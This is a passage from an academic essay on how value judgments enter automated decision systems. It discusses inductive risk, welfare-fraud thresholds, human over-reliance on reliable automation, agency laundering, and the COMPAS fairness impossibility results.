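The agency would still be making a moral judgment if it chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. That threshold would be 0.5, with 200 mistakes in total, compared with 240 at 0.8 and 320 at 0.2. Counting mistakes this way treats a false accusation as no worse than a missed fraud, and a missed fraud as no worse than a false accusation. Someone who thinks false accusations are more than nine times as bad as missed frauds should not flag anyone on this evidence.

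The example also helps answer Pitt's charge of triviality. All three thresholds flag the 100 most suspicious claims and clear the 400 least suspicious. The verdict on the other 500 depends on the threshold, although the evidence and the program's estimates stay the same. Every decision may involve values in Rudner's sense, but here those values determine the outcome for half of the claimants.

Outsiders can misjudge an agency's moral views if they infer them from its threshold. Flagging the highest-scoring tenth of the 1,000 claims, as Rotterdam did with its own scores, would select the same 100 people as a threshold of 0.8. But an agency might choose a tenth only because it lacked the staff to check more. Its budget would still reflect a judgment about how much checking is worth paying for, but it would not show that officials considered false accusations especially bad.

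The formula also treats all false alarms as equally harmful, but the harm depends on what the agency does next. A phone call asking for a missing document does little harm to an honest claimant, whereas a frozen payment may leave her unable to pay rent. An agency that replaced freezes with phone calls would have a reason to lower its threshold even if its program and its view of fraud had not changed.

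### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept any of them, and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. A sample contains no active virus, which makes it probable to some degree that the whole batch is safe. The hypothesis does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe therefore cannot serve both the physician and the veterinarian. Always applying the stricter standard does not help, because it is the wrong standard for the monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can compare it with what is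 at stake in their own decision.

Jeffrey would object to building the threshold into the program, though he would accept its arithmetic, which follows from the standard criterion of rational choice he used himself. On his view, the program should report only the probability, such as 0.9 or 0.3. This is sensible advice for an agency that might use the same estimates for investigations and for friendly phone calls, since the two uses call for different thresholds.

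Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account does not look much like real science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for instance, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

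More recently, according to Ratti and Russo's *Science and Values*, the philosopher Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions if they state their uncertainty openly and word their findings carefully. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that these scientists must make value judgments to put their results into a form that someone else can act on. Screening software raises the same difficulty whenever it turns a probability into a label such as "high risk".

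### Douglas on choices made before the result

Jeffrey's proposal works only if scientists can arrive at the probability without making value judgments. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that they often cannot. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats exposed to dioxin, which became central to American regulation. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, and counted a different number of tumors each time: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review used a new classification meant to be clearer, but they still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote.

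A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless may leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, while treating every one as cancer risks imposing needless costs on industry. A regulator who sees only the final estimate cannot weigh those risks, because someone else has already decided how to classify the borderline slides. A 1990 count of such growths led Maine to relax its regulation of the chemical.

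The counts can also be misinterpreted because, with only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. A scientist who finds no visible effect at the lowest dose may conclude that this dose is safe, or that the study was too small to reveal any harm.

Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgment is never evidence for a hypothesis, so scientists may not see whatever they would like to see. Values matter only because the evidence leaves room for error and someone must decide which error to risk. She also approves of hiding from pathologists which animals received the chemical, but in this study the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could often tell.

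Welfare files also include borderline cases. Someone who finds that a claimant failed to report two weeks' wages has to decide whether to record fraud or an honest mistake, and a program trained on those records learns from the decision. If the people labelling the training files had recorded a third of the frauds in similar cases as mistakes, the program would have given the 300 claims a fraud probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3. An agency that considered a missed fraud three times as bad as a false alarm would set its threshold at 0.25, so it would flag all 300 people under the stricter labelling and none under the more lenient one. The program reports only a probability in both cases, as Jeffrey recommended, and nobody could tell from that number how strict the labelling had been.

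### Whether a system that outputs only a score escapes

Programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend are a good test of Jeffrey's view because they typically give a judge a score rather than a decision. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because their designers have to make trade-offs and how they make them reflects what they value. He draws on the idea of *epistemic risk*, which Ratti and Russo trace to his work with Rebecca Kukla. This is the risk of error at any point in producing knowledge, including the choice of data and methods, whereas Rudner considered only the final step of accepting a hypothesis.

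In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether the argument applies to COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges use, best known for a dispute over whether its errors are fair to Black defendants. Its maker's guide describes five steps in handling a case and places COMPAS in the first, assessment, leaving interpretation and planning to people. A judge might use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. The score would be like Jeffrey's vaccine estimate, and the judge would make the value judgments.

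Johnson replies that judges treat the score as authoritative, and cites research in which such scores influenced their rulings. This gives developers good reason to consider how courts will use their work, but it does not show that the score itself depends on a value judgment, since people can defer too much even to a neutral number. She also replies that most machine-learning programs do classify people, so the defense would cover few of them. She is probably right, but she thereby concedes that a program that does not classify people might avoid value judgments.

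Johnson also discusses the loss function, and this gives her a stronger case. Developers train a program by penalizing its wrong predictions, and the *loss function* is the formula that sets the penalties. Suppose the developers of the welfare program want it to miss fewer frauds, so they make each error on a fraudulent file count four times as much as an error on an honest one. With the logarithmic penalties that developers commonly use for probabilities, a claim with a true fraud probability of *p* will then tend toward this score:

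4p / (4p + 1 − p)

A claim with a true probability of 0.3 gets a score of about 0.63, while one with a true probability of 0.05 gets about 0.17. These scores incorporate the developers' view that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that flags every score above 0.5 will therefore flag the same 600 claims as an agency that applies a threshold of 0.2 to the true probabilities, even if it believes it is treating both mistakes as equally bad.

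Jeffrey could fairly reply that 0.63 is no longer the probability of fraud and that the developers should correct it. An auditor could detect the problem by checking how many claims with that score turned out to be fraudulent, but only with access to the outcomes. Even a corrected score would depend on how people labelled the training files.

Johnson's most ambitious argument comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, who denies that a sharp line separates values that help people find the truth, such as simplicity, from social or political ones. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, leaving many with enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson blames a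 preference for simplicity in a society that treated the male body as the standard.

The example may not need so strong a conclusion. Almost anyone would consider a dose that leaves patients unfit to drive the next day a failure, including researchers who care only about accuracy. Douglas's argument seems to explain the example better. The researchers took a risk when they assumed that men and women would respond alike, and the harm fell mostly on women. A developer who fits one simple model to everybody takes the same kind of risk, whether or not simplicity is a political value.

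A score also reflects a choice about which question to ask, and that choice is not neutral even when the answer is a probability. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) argues that the central ethical debate about risk assessment concerns its purpose, not simply bias or accuracy. A court that asks how likely a defendant is to reoffend will learn whom to worry about, but it may not learn what would make another offence less likely, such as addiction treatment or housing.

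Jeffrey's advice is still worth following where practical. A judge or an official, rather than the program, then sets the threshold, and can explain it and adjust it when the stakes change. But the people who built the program still choose what to predict, which labels to use and the loss function.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Rudner's argument depends on uncertainty. If a program could identify fraudulent claims with certainty, it would assign every claim a probability of 0 or 1, and thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 would flag the same people. Some classifications would still require value judgments, because the words for their categories both describe and evaluate.

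"Toxic" is a common category in programs that moderate online comments. A moderator who knows exactly what a commenter wrote, what he meant and how every reader felt still has to decide whether friends who swear at each other are being toxic, and whether a polite remark is toxic if it drives someone out of the conversation. Similarly, the patient in greatest need of medical care might be the sickest one or the one who would benefit most from treatment, and one American health program measured need by past spending. Teachers who agree on every fact about an essay can disagree about its quality if one cares more about originality and the other about grammar.

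Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, a term they owe to Bernard Williams. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate something without describing it in much detail. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, examines what happens when scientists use thick concepts. She calls a hypothesis a *mixed claim* if it meets two conditions. It must be an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables must presuppose a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is one about what is good for a person.)

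One of Alexandrova's examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being in at least three ways: as a favorable balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Anyone who chooses between these measures takes a position on what it means for a life to go well. Researchers can do this without realizing it. Some use the questionnaire that the founders of their field adopted, which Alexandrova counts as an implicit commitment. A company that buys a ready-made toxicity filter similarly accepts its maker's idea of acceptable speech.

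Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from inductive risk. More data on commuters would make mistakes about the link less likely but would not show which of the three measures captures a good life. The claim would remain value-laden even if scientists set their standards of evidence without considering moral consequences. Improving a program's accuracy may therefore do nothing to resolve a complaint about how it defines toxicity or need.

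### Fixing the definition and then measuring

The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a way to keep values out of the measurement. He distinguished *appraising*, or endorsing an ideal and judging whether something lives up to it, from *estimating*, or judging how far something has the features that an ideal describes. A doctor can estimate from a blood count whether a patient is anemic without appraising anemia as bad. Similarly, an agency could state its definition openly and then measure against it objectively. Critics could reject the definition, but they could not call the measurement a matter of opinion.

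This reply works well for some evaluation systems. Once CNAF has set the minimum size and duration of the overpayments it looks for, two auditors with the same file should agree on whether a household meets the definition, even if one of them thinks the definition is unfair. A published definition also gives people who object something specific to challenge.

Defining a category does less to remove value judgments when the definition itself contains evaluative words. If a platform defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or disrespectful, its reviewers must still make a value judgment, now about rudeness or disrespect instead of toxicity. The platform could avoid this by listing forbidden words, but the list would flag friends who swear and miss polite insults. Even technical definitions leave some room for judgment, as the seven pathologists found.

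Qualifications about what a score measures also tend to get lost. A developer may state that a score measures the share of hired raters who found a comment rude, but when a moderator sees "toxicity: 0.8" on a screen, it looks like a fact about the comment. Similarly, a hospital that ranks patients by past spending may have measured spending accurately, but a doctor who reads the ranking as a measure of need will draw conclusions that the measurement does not support.

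Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims should stay in science and can be objective. She proposes three rules for them: uncover the value judgments in methods and measures, check whether those judgments hold up across disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a summary of her book, she writes that the field's legitimacy depends on making value judgments openly, including the people concerned and paying attention to conflicts between values, rather than on getting well-being "right".

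A hospital could apply her rules by ranking its patients under several reasonable definitions of need. Patients who rank near the top under every definition have little stake in the choice between them. The hospital should consult the patients whose rank depends on the definition it picks, and it can't identify them if it tries only one definition.

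## Who sets the standard and who is judged by it

A hospital that has not asked its patients what should count as need may reply that a doctor reads every ranking and can overrule it. Courts, schools and benefits agencies can say something similar, because a judge, teacher or caseworker often reviews the program's judgment before it affects anyone. How well this review protects people depends on how reviewers behave when they supervise a program that is usually right.

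### The control problem

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli, with Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, used the term *control problem* for the tendency of people who supervise reliable automated systems to become complacent, rely on the system too much or lose confidence in their own judgment. The four drew on decades of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators, especially Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The main irony she describes is that the more advanced a control system is, the more its human operator's contribution may matter.

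They divide the problem into four parts. The first is *capacity*. A supervisor usually can't check a program's decisions in real time, because the program works faster and takes more factors into account. Bainbridge added that if an organization automated a decision because human judgment was not good enough, it makes little sense to have a human judge which of the program's decisions to accept. The second is *attention*. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The third is *attitude*. People who trust a system stop looking for its mistakes, particularly when they have other work to do, and some ignore contrary evidence from their own senses. The fourth is keeping skills *current*. A caseworker who has spent years approving a program's recommendations may no longer be good at assessing a claim without one.

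Reliability makes this worse because it gives operators a good reason to relax. Suppose a program gives 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and a wary caseworker catches 90 per cent of the mistakes. She misses 20. A better program makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, but she has come to trust it and catches just 10 per cent of them, so she misses 18. The better program makes a tenth as many mistakes, yet almost as many people end up with a wrong verdict. If it made only one mistake, it would matter much less that she missed it.

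Zerilli and his co-authors doubt that anyone can cure the tendency. It affects experts as much as novices, training does little, and people who share the job of monitoring may each make less effort. They suggest working around it. When the stakes are high, an organization can wait until a program is considerably better than human experts, or use one so plainly imperfect that people stay alert. It can also divide the decision, giving some parts to near-perfect software and leaving people with absorbing work on the rest. They also see promise in "catch trials", deliberate errors meant to keep supervisors watchful, though they want more research on whether these work.

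Their model case is a program that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of fault, planned to introduce by the end of 2018. The agency handled about two million claims a year and accepted about 96 per cent of them. The program could accept simple claims, such as one for stitches, but it could not decline any and would pass difficult ones to staff, so nobody would lose cover through the program alone. Staff might still come to see a referral as a sign that something was wrong with the claim, which would bring back part of the problem.

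### From missed errors to unexamined values

The control problem is about mistakes, but an operator who defers to a program can also pass on values. The program applies the standard its evaluator chose, and the operator applies it too without examining it, so it reaches the person being judged as if two parties had considered it. The gap between those who set a standard and those who are judged by it but cannot change it can be called the *control gap*. This gap in values is an inference from the 2019 work, which describes the mechanism but is about operators who miss errors. Zerilli and six co-authors returned to the subject in *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Reimer (2021), who reviewed the book for a London School of Economics blog, describes its chapter on control as an introduction to when and whether people should delegate effective control to AI systems, which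 is also a different question from who chose the standard.

A reputation for reliability can protect a standard for years. A risk-assessment system in Washington, D.C., operated for 14 years before anyone challenged it successfully in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed this to people having long assumed that the system had been rigorously validated.

Even an alert operator may not question the standard. A French controller can check carefully whether a household owes 700 euros and never ask whether 600 is the right floor, because her job is to apply the floor. The control gap can therefore remain after the control problem is solved, and some solutions to the control problem could widen the gap. A program is better than human only by some standard, normally the evaluator's. Zerilli and his co-authors think that once a program is much better, it will hardly matter if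 people follow it without much thought. That is sensible for an automatic gearbox, but with a program that ranks patients by need, it could remove the last person likely to notice that the program measures need badly. Their principle that designers should let users adapt a system to their own requirements does help, because it would give a doctor some influence over the standard, though not her patient.

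The gap is less serious when people choose to consult a machine. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They worry that someone who treats a chatbot's advice as neutral information may adopt values from its training and its developer's decisions. They also say that nobody yet knows how common such delegation is. A person who asks a chatbot whether to take a job is both operator and subject, and unlike a claimant whose benefit has been frozen, she can ignore the answer.

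Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, already use "control gap" for something else. They discuss harm from machines that act without supervision, where some philosophers fear that nobody would be to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think that some of this harm is blameless and that the blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. For them the real problem is risk. A machine can cause things to happen but cannot respond to moral reasons as a person can, so it endangers others unless its design makes up for this deficiency. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, apply the idea to organizations as well and list four ways to close the gap: making the agent capable of moral judgment, giving people meaningful control over it, safety engineering and social control.

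Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's control gap is a shortfall in how well a machine or organization governs what it does, whereas a control gap over values lies between groups of people. A driverless car could be safe enough to avoid the first gap and still follow rules about whom to protect that no pedestrian had any say in. A car could also follow rules that citizens voted on and still be unsafe because its brakes are bad.

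### Evaluators with aims of their own

A control gap is more troubling because evaluators don't always want what everybody else wants. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that evaluators have their own interests, though research on automated evaluation often treats them as neutral parties whom applicants try to fool. In their model, society wants to find people with some property, such as skill in practicing law, and leaves the search to an evaluator, such as a law firm, which designs a test.

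An evaluation can go wrong in three ways. A candidate's performance may not reflect her ability, because she slept badly or has learned tricks for passing. The test may be a poor proxy for what the evaluator is looking for. Or the evaluator may be looking for something other than what society wants.

To keep these apart, the model describes each person's situation as a *state*, detailed enough to include how she came by her skills. I_s is the set of states that society wants to select, I_e is the set that the evaluator wants to select, and P is the set that passes the test. R is the set that a given person can reach with the effort she has available. In a good evaluation, a state that people can and probably will reach is in P if and only if it is in I_s.

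The researchers illustrate this with a deliberately cartoonish firm that wants lawyers from affluent families and uses golf to find them.

| Candidate | Serves society's aim (I_s) | Serves the firm's aim (I_e) | Passes (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record, grew up playing golf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same background, but ill on the interview day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong record, learned golf at law school | Yes | No | Yes |
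| Strong record, no golf and few chances to network | Yes | No | No |
| Weak record, grew up playing golf, networked on the course | No | Yes | Yes |

The woman who took golf lessons gamed the test, and as a result the firm hired the kind of lawyer society wanted. Evaluators often defend secrecy as a protection against gaming. Laufer and colleagues cite legal scholars who object that this defense presumes the evaluator's interests match society's. Where they don't match, gaming may improve the outcome, and secrecy mainly protects the evaluator.

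Applying the model to CNAF reveals a problem that better prediction can't fix. If society wants families to receive the right amount, a score that perfectly predicted large overpayments would still miss every underpaid household. The model can't be used to determine whether society does want that, because society's aim is one of its assumptions. Its creators acknowledge that society has no single set of goals.

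Giving the people who are graded or scored what they want would not always help either. Laufer and colleagues discuss grade inflation at American universities, where a study of 200 institutions found that A's rose from 15 per cent of letter grades in 1960 to 43 per cent in 2009. Students like high grades, and universities benefit from contented graduates who find jobs and make donations. The subject and the evaluator agree, but employers may suffer because they can no longer tell which graduates excelled.

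Evaluators can also hide their aims. When results depart from what an institution claims to want, it can blame the difficulty of measurement, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that is the real reason. Laufer and colleagues cite "holistic review" in college admissions, which leaves aptitude for college undefined and lets colleges favor the friends of trustees.

### Uncontrolled power and correct verdicts

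In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) argues that even when an evaluator wants what society wants and its program measures it well, the people it judges may still have a complaint. She draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly the work of Philip Pettit. Liberals commonly think of freedom as the absence of interference, while republicans think of it as the absence of *domination*, which means subjection to power that is both superior and unaccountable. A benevolent dictator who leaves everybody alone still dominates them, because he could change his mind and nobody could stop him. Maas thinks that living with that insecurity makes it harder to flourish, even if the abuse never comes.

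Maas gives the example of a bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan. Applicants need approval and cannot grant it themselves, so they depend on the bank and on whoever built the program. Following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maas argues that this dependence gives the bank and the developers power over them. That power becomes domination when applicants have no effective way to hold the bank and the developers to account. A democratic government also has power over its citizens, but it need not dominate them, because they can contest what it does. Domination is greater the more a person depends on the powerful party, the further its power reaches and the more arbitrarily it can act.

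People who depend more on an evaluator may also have more ways of holding it to account. Someone who wants a loan may be able to try another bank, while a French family cannot claim its benefits from another agency. But the benefits agency, CNAF, has an ethics committee, has published the source code of its new model and has to defend the earlier one in court, whereas a private vendor may keep its formula secret.

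A fixed formula benefits claimants because it treats like cases alike and leaves a caseworker no room for spite. But it may not reduce domination, because it moves discretion to whoever can rewrite the formula, who can then change the treatment of every claimant at once.

Maas's argument is more persuasive to those who object to the benevolent dictator even when he does no harm. Someone who objects only to harm will say that an agency which has paid a family correctly for twenty years has not wronged it. A republican will reply that the family was lucky. Anyone who agrees has a reason to want people to be able to contest decisions even when they have found no error. Maas recommends external audits, legal rules and designs that make decisions easier to contest. She argues that making a program more explainable is not enough, because an applicant who understands a decision may have no more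 power over it than before.

### Moving responsibility onto the system

An evaluator is harder to hold to account if it can blame the program. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to laundering money by mixing illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. They imagine a university department head who wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

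An agent *launders its agency*, on their definition, when five conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It gives another person, process or machine a causal role in the matter.
3. It presents what that person, process or machine does as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures the extent of its own causal role.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

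The last condition allows for honest delegation. A department head who sets up a committee because she believes in democratic decisions owes her colleagues an explanation of why she set it up, and she can give one.

Houston's school district meets all five conditions, according to Rubel and colleagues. From 2012 it used EVAAS, a proprietary program, to rate teachers by their students' progress on standardized tests, and in the first three years it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers with ineffective ratings. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of student progress, which is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. The American Statistical Association has noted that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. The district also refused to correct individual ratings. Changing the data for one teacher would have meant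 paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have altered everyone else's ratings. The teachers later won in court on due process grounds, but until then the district could attribute the dismissals to a measurement.

Rubel and colleagues clear the Wisconsin courts in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS risk score before sentencing him. The state's supreme court required judges to have independent reasons for a sentence, which leaves the responsibility with them. The control problem makes this requirement less reassuring, because a judge who has seen a high score may sincerely find other reasons for the sentence it suggests. The researchers recognize this possibility, but say that it would obscure the program's role rather than the court's. The distinction matters little to the defendant, since the reasons on record would not be the ones that decided his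 case.

A claim of complexity can serve the same purpose as a claim of reliability. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company whose robotic toy injures a child. If the company says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the accident, it draws attention away from its decision to sell the toy without full testing.

### Whether human judges are easier to challenge

Much of this criticism also applies to people. Students do not choose their teacher's idea of good prose, and defendants cannot inspect a judge's mind. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard of openness that people do not meet. A loan officer may favor a well-groomed applicant, for instance, and people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. The researchers concede that developing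 an algorithm always involves some value judgments, but they think developers can often correct skewed data, whereas human prejudice may persist despite any amount of contrary evidence.

People seem to apply a double standard. Bonezzi (2022) notes that judges, recruiters and doctors have no general duty to explain how they reach decisions, and reports experiments in which people demanded less transparency from humans than from algorithms. Young (2022), who described the research for the British Psychological Society, reports the proposed explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

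Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and the second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks weak, because if both are opaque, perhaps both should be more open. It may also be reasonable to ask for more transparency where more is possible, since an agency can publish its formula but nobody can publish a judge's thoughts.

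Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but want it to consist of reasons that people can use rather than a description of a program's inner workings. A claimant who asks why the floor is 600 euros wants exactly that kind of reason, so the double-standard objection does not apply to her. It is a stronger objection to demands to inspect every connection in a neural network, though even these sometimes make sense. Zerilli and colleagues themselves give the example of face-recognition software that might reject passport photographs of Asian applicants because their eyes appear closed. "Your eyes are closed" is an intelligible reason, but it is false, and somebody has to examine how the software learned to recognize faces to find out why it produced that reason.

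Another reply to the objection is that a program can apply one standard to far more people than any judge or teacher could. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss *algorithmic monoculture*, the risk that many decision makers who rely on the same algorithm will leave society worse off, even if it makes each of them more accurate. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so about 3 people are rejected everywhere. If all five use one program with the same error rate, 2,000 people are rejected everywhere. The total number of wrong rejections is 10,000 in both cases. Even if the program halved the error rate, all five employers would still reject 1,000 qualified people.

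Employers' mistakes are not independent even without software, because employers who share a prejudice will turn away many of the same people. Uniformity therefore makes a difference of degree. It also matters within a single agency, where a claimant who asks for a second caseworker gains little if both look at the same score. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that people who delegate to doctors or lawyers can contest the advice they get, and that these professionals are accountable for it. This difference between professionals and automated systems lies in their institutions rather than their minds, and an evaluator could reduce it by giving people someone to complain to.

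Uniformity can also help challengers. An auditor can run the same program on two files that differ only in the claimant's sex, which is hardly possible with a caseworker who remembers the first file. One successful objection to a shared standard can help everyone it affects, whereas caseworkers who each apply their own standard would have to be persuaded one at a time. These advantages depend on access to the program and on the evaluator's willingness, or legal duty, to change it.

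Scale and uniformity are thus reasons to demand more from anyone whose standard applies to many people, whether or not they use a computer, but they do not refute the claim that human judges are opaque. A handwritten rulebook for Rotterdam's 30,000 welfare recipients would have needed as much public justification as the city's model did, while a program one teacher wrote to mark her own class's spelling tests would need much less.

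## What mathematics shows about unavoidable choices

An agency that has to justify its standard to thousands of people usually cannot satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness at once. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, after a public argument about the COMPAS risk score. A developer who tries to combine many people's preferences into one standard faces a similar problem.

### The dispute over COMPAS

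COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the evidence, which came from Broward County, Florida, where the courts used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to court and jail records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

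| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 as medium or high risk, which gives a *false positive rate* of 45 per cent. For white defendants the rate was 23 per cent. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white ones.

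Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, argued that the score was fair because its *positive predictive value* was about the same for Black and white defendants. This value is the share of defendants with a medium or high rating who reoffended, which was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also *calibrated* by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

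Both sides had their figures right, but they had asked different questions about the same eight numbers. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to flag him anyway. ProPublica made much the same point in its reply to Northpointe, saying that the company's test was useful to its customers, who were mainly judges, but that the results looked very different to defendants whom the program had wrongly classified as future criminals.

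According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affects the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

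### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities constrain one another in any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend that it flags anyway.

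The equation follows from counting. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged. Dividing by 1 − p gives the false flags as a share of the people who do not reoffend.

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of all its flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The program flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the other 700 people, so the false positive rate is about 0.17.

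The developer could instead equalize the error rates, for example by giving the second group a false positive rate of 0.40 as well. The program would then flag 280 people in that group who do not reoffend, along with the same 180 who do. A flagged person would have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group but only a 39 per cent chance in the second.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27 per cent, far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

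All three measures can be equal when the base rates are equal. They can also be equal when the program never raises a false alarm, because 1 − PPV is then zero. That is unrealistic for predicting crime, even if the program is allowed to miss some reoffenders. Moving the threshold does not help much. Chouldechova found a large imbalance even at a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which critics thought was too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, in which the gap did not close at any threshold.

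### The same conflict in scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a court cannot avoid the problem by using the score itself instead of turning it into a yes or no. The paper considers three conditions. *Calibration within groups* requires, for example, that 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. *Balance for the positive class* requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

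The reason is similar to the one behind Chouldechova's equation. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do, and suppose both averages are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

Rearranging gives x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same *x* and *y* only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

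Their theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing COMPAS with a judge who estimates risk herself would not remove the conflict. They deliberately made no recommendation about which condition to give up. The proof also takes the definition of reoffending as given. The Broward County figures count arrests, and if police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would meet all three conditions and still pass that unequal treatment on to defendants.

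### How much room is left

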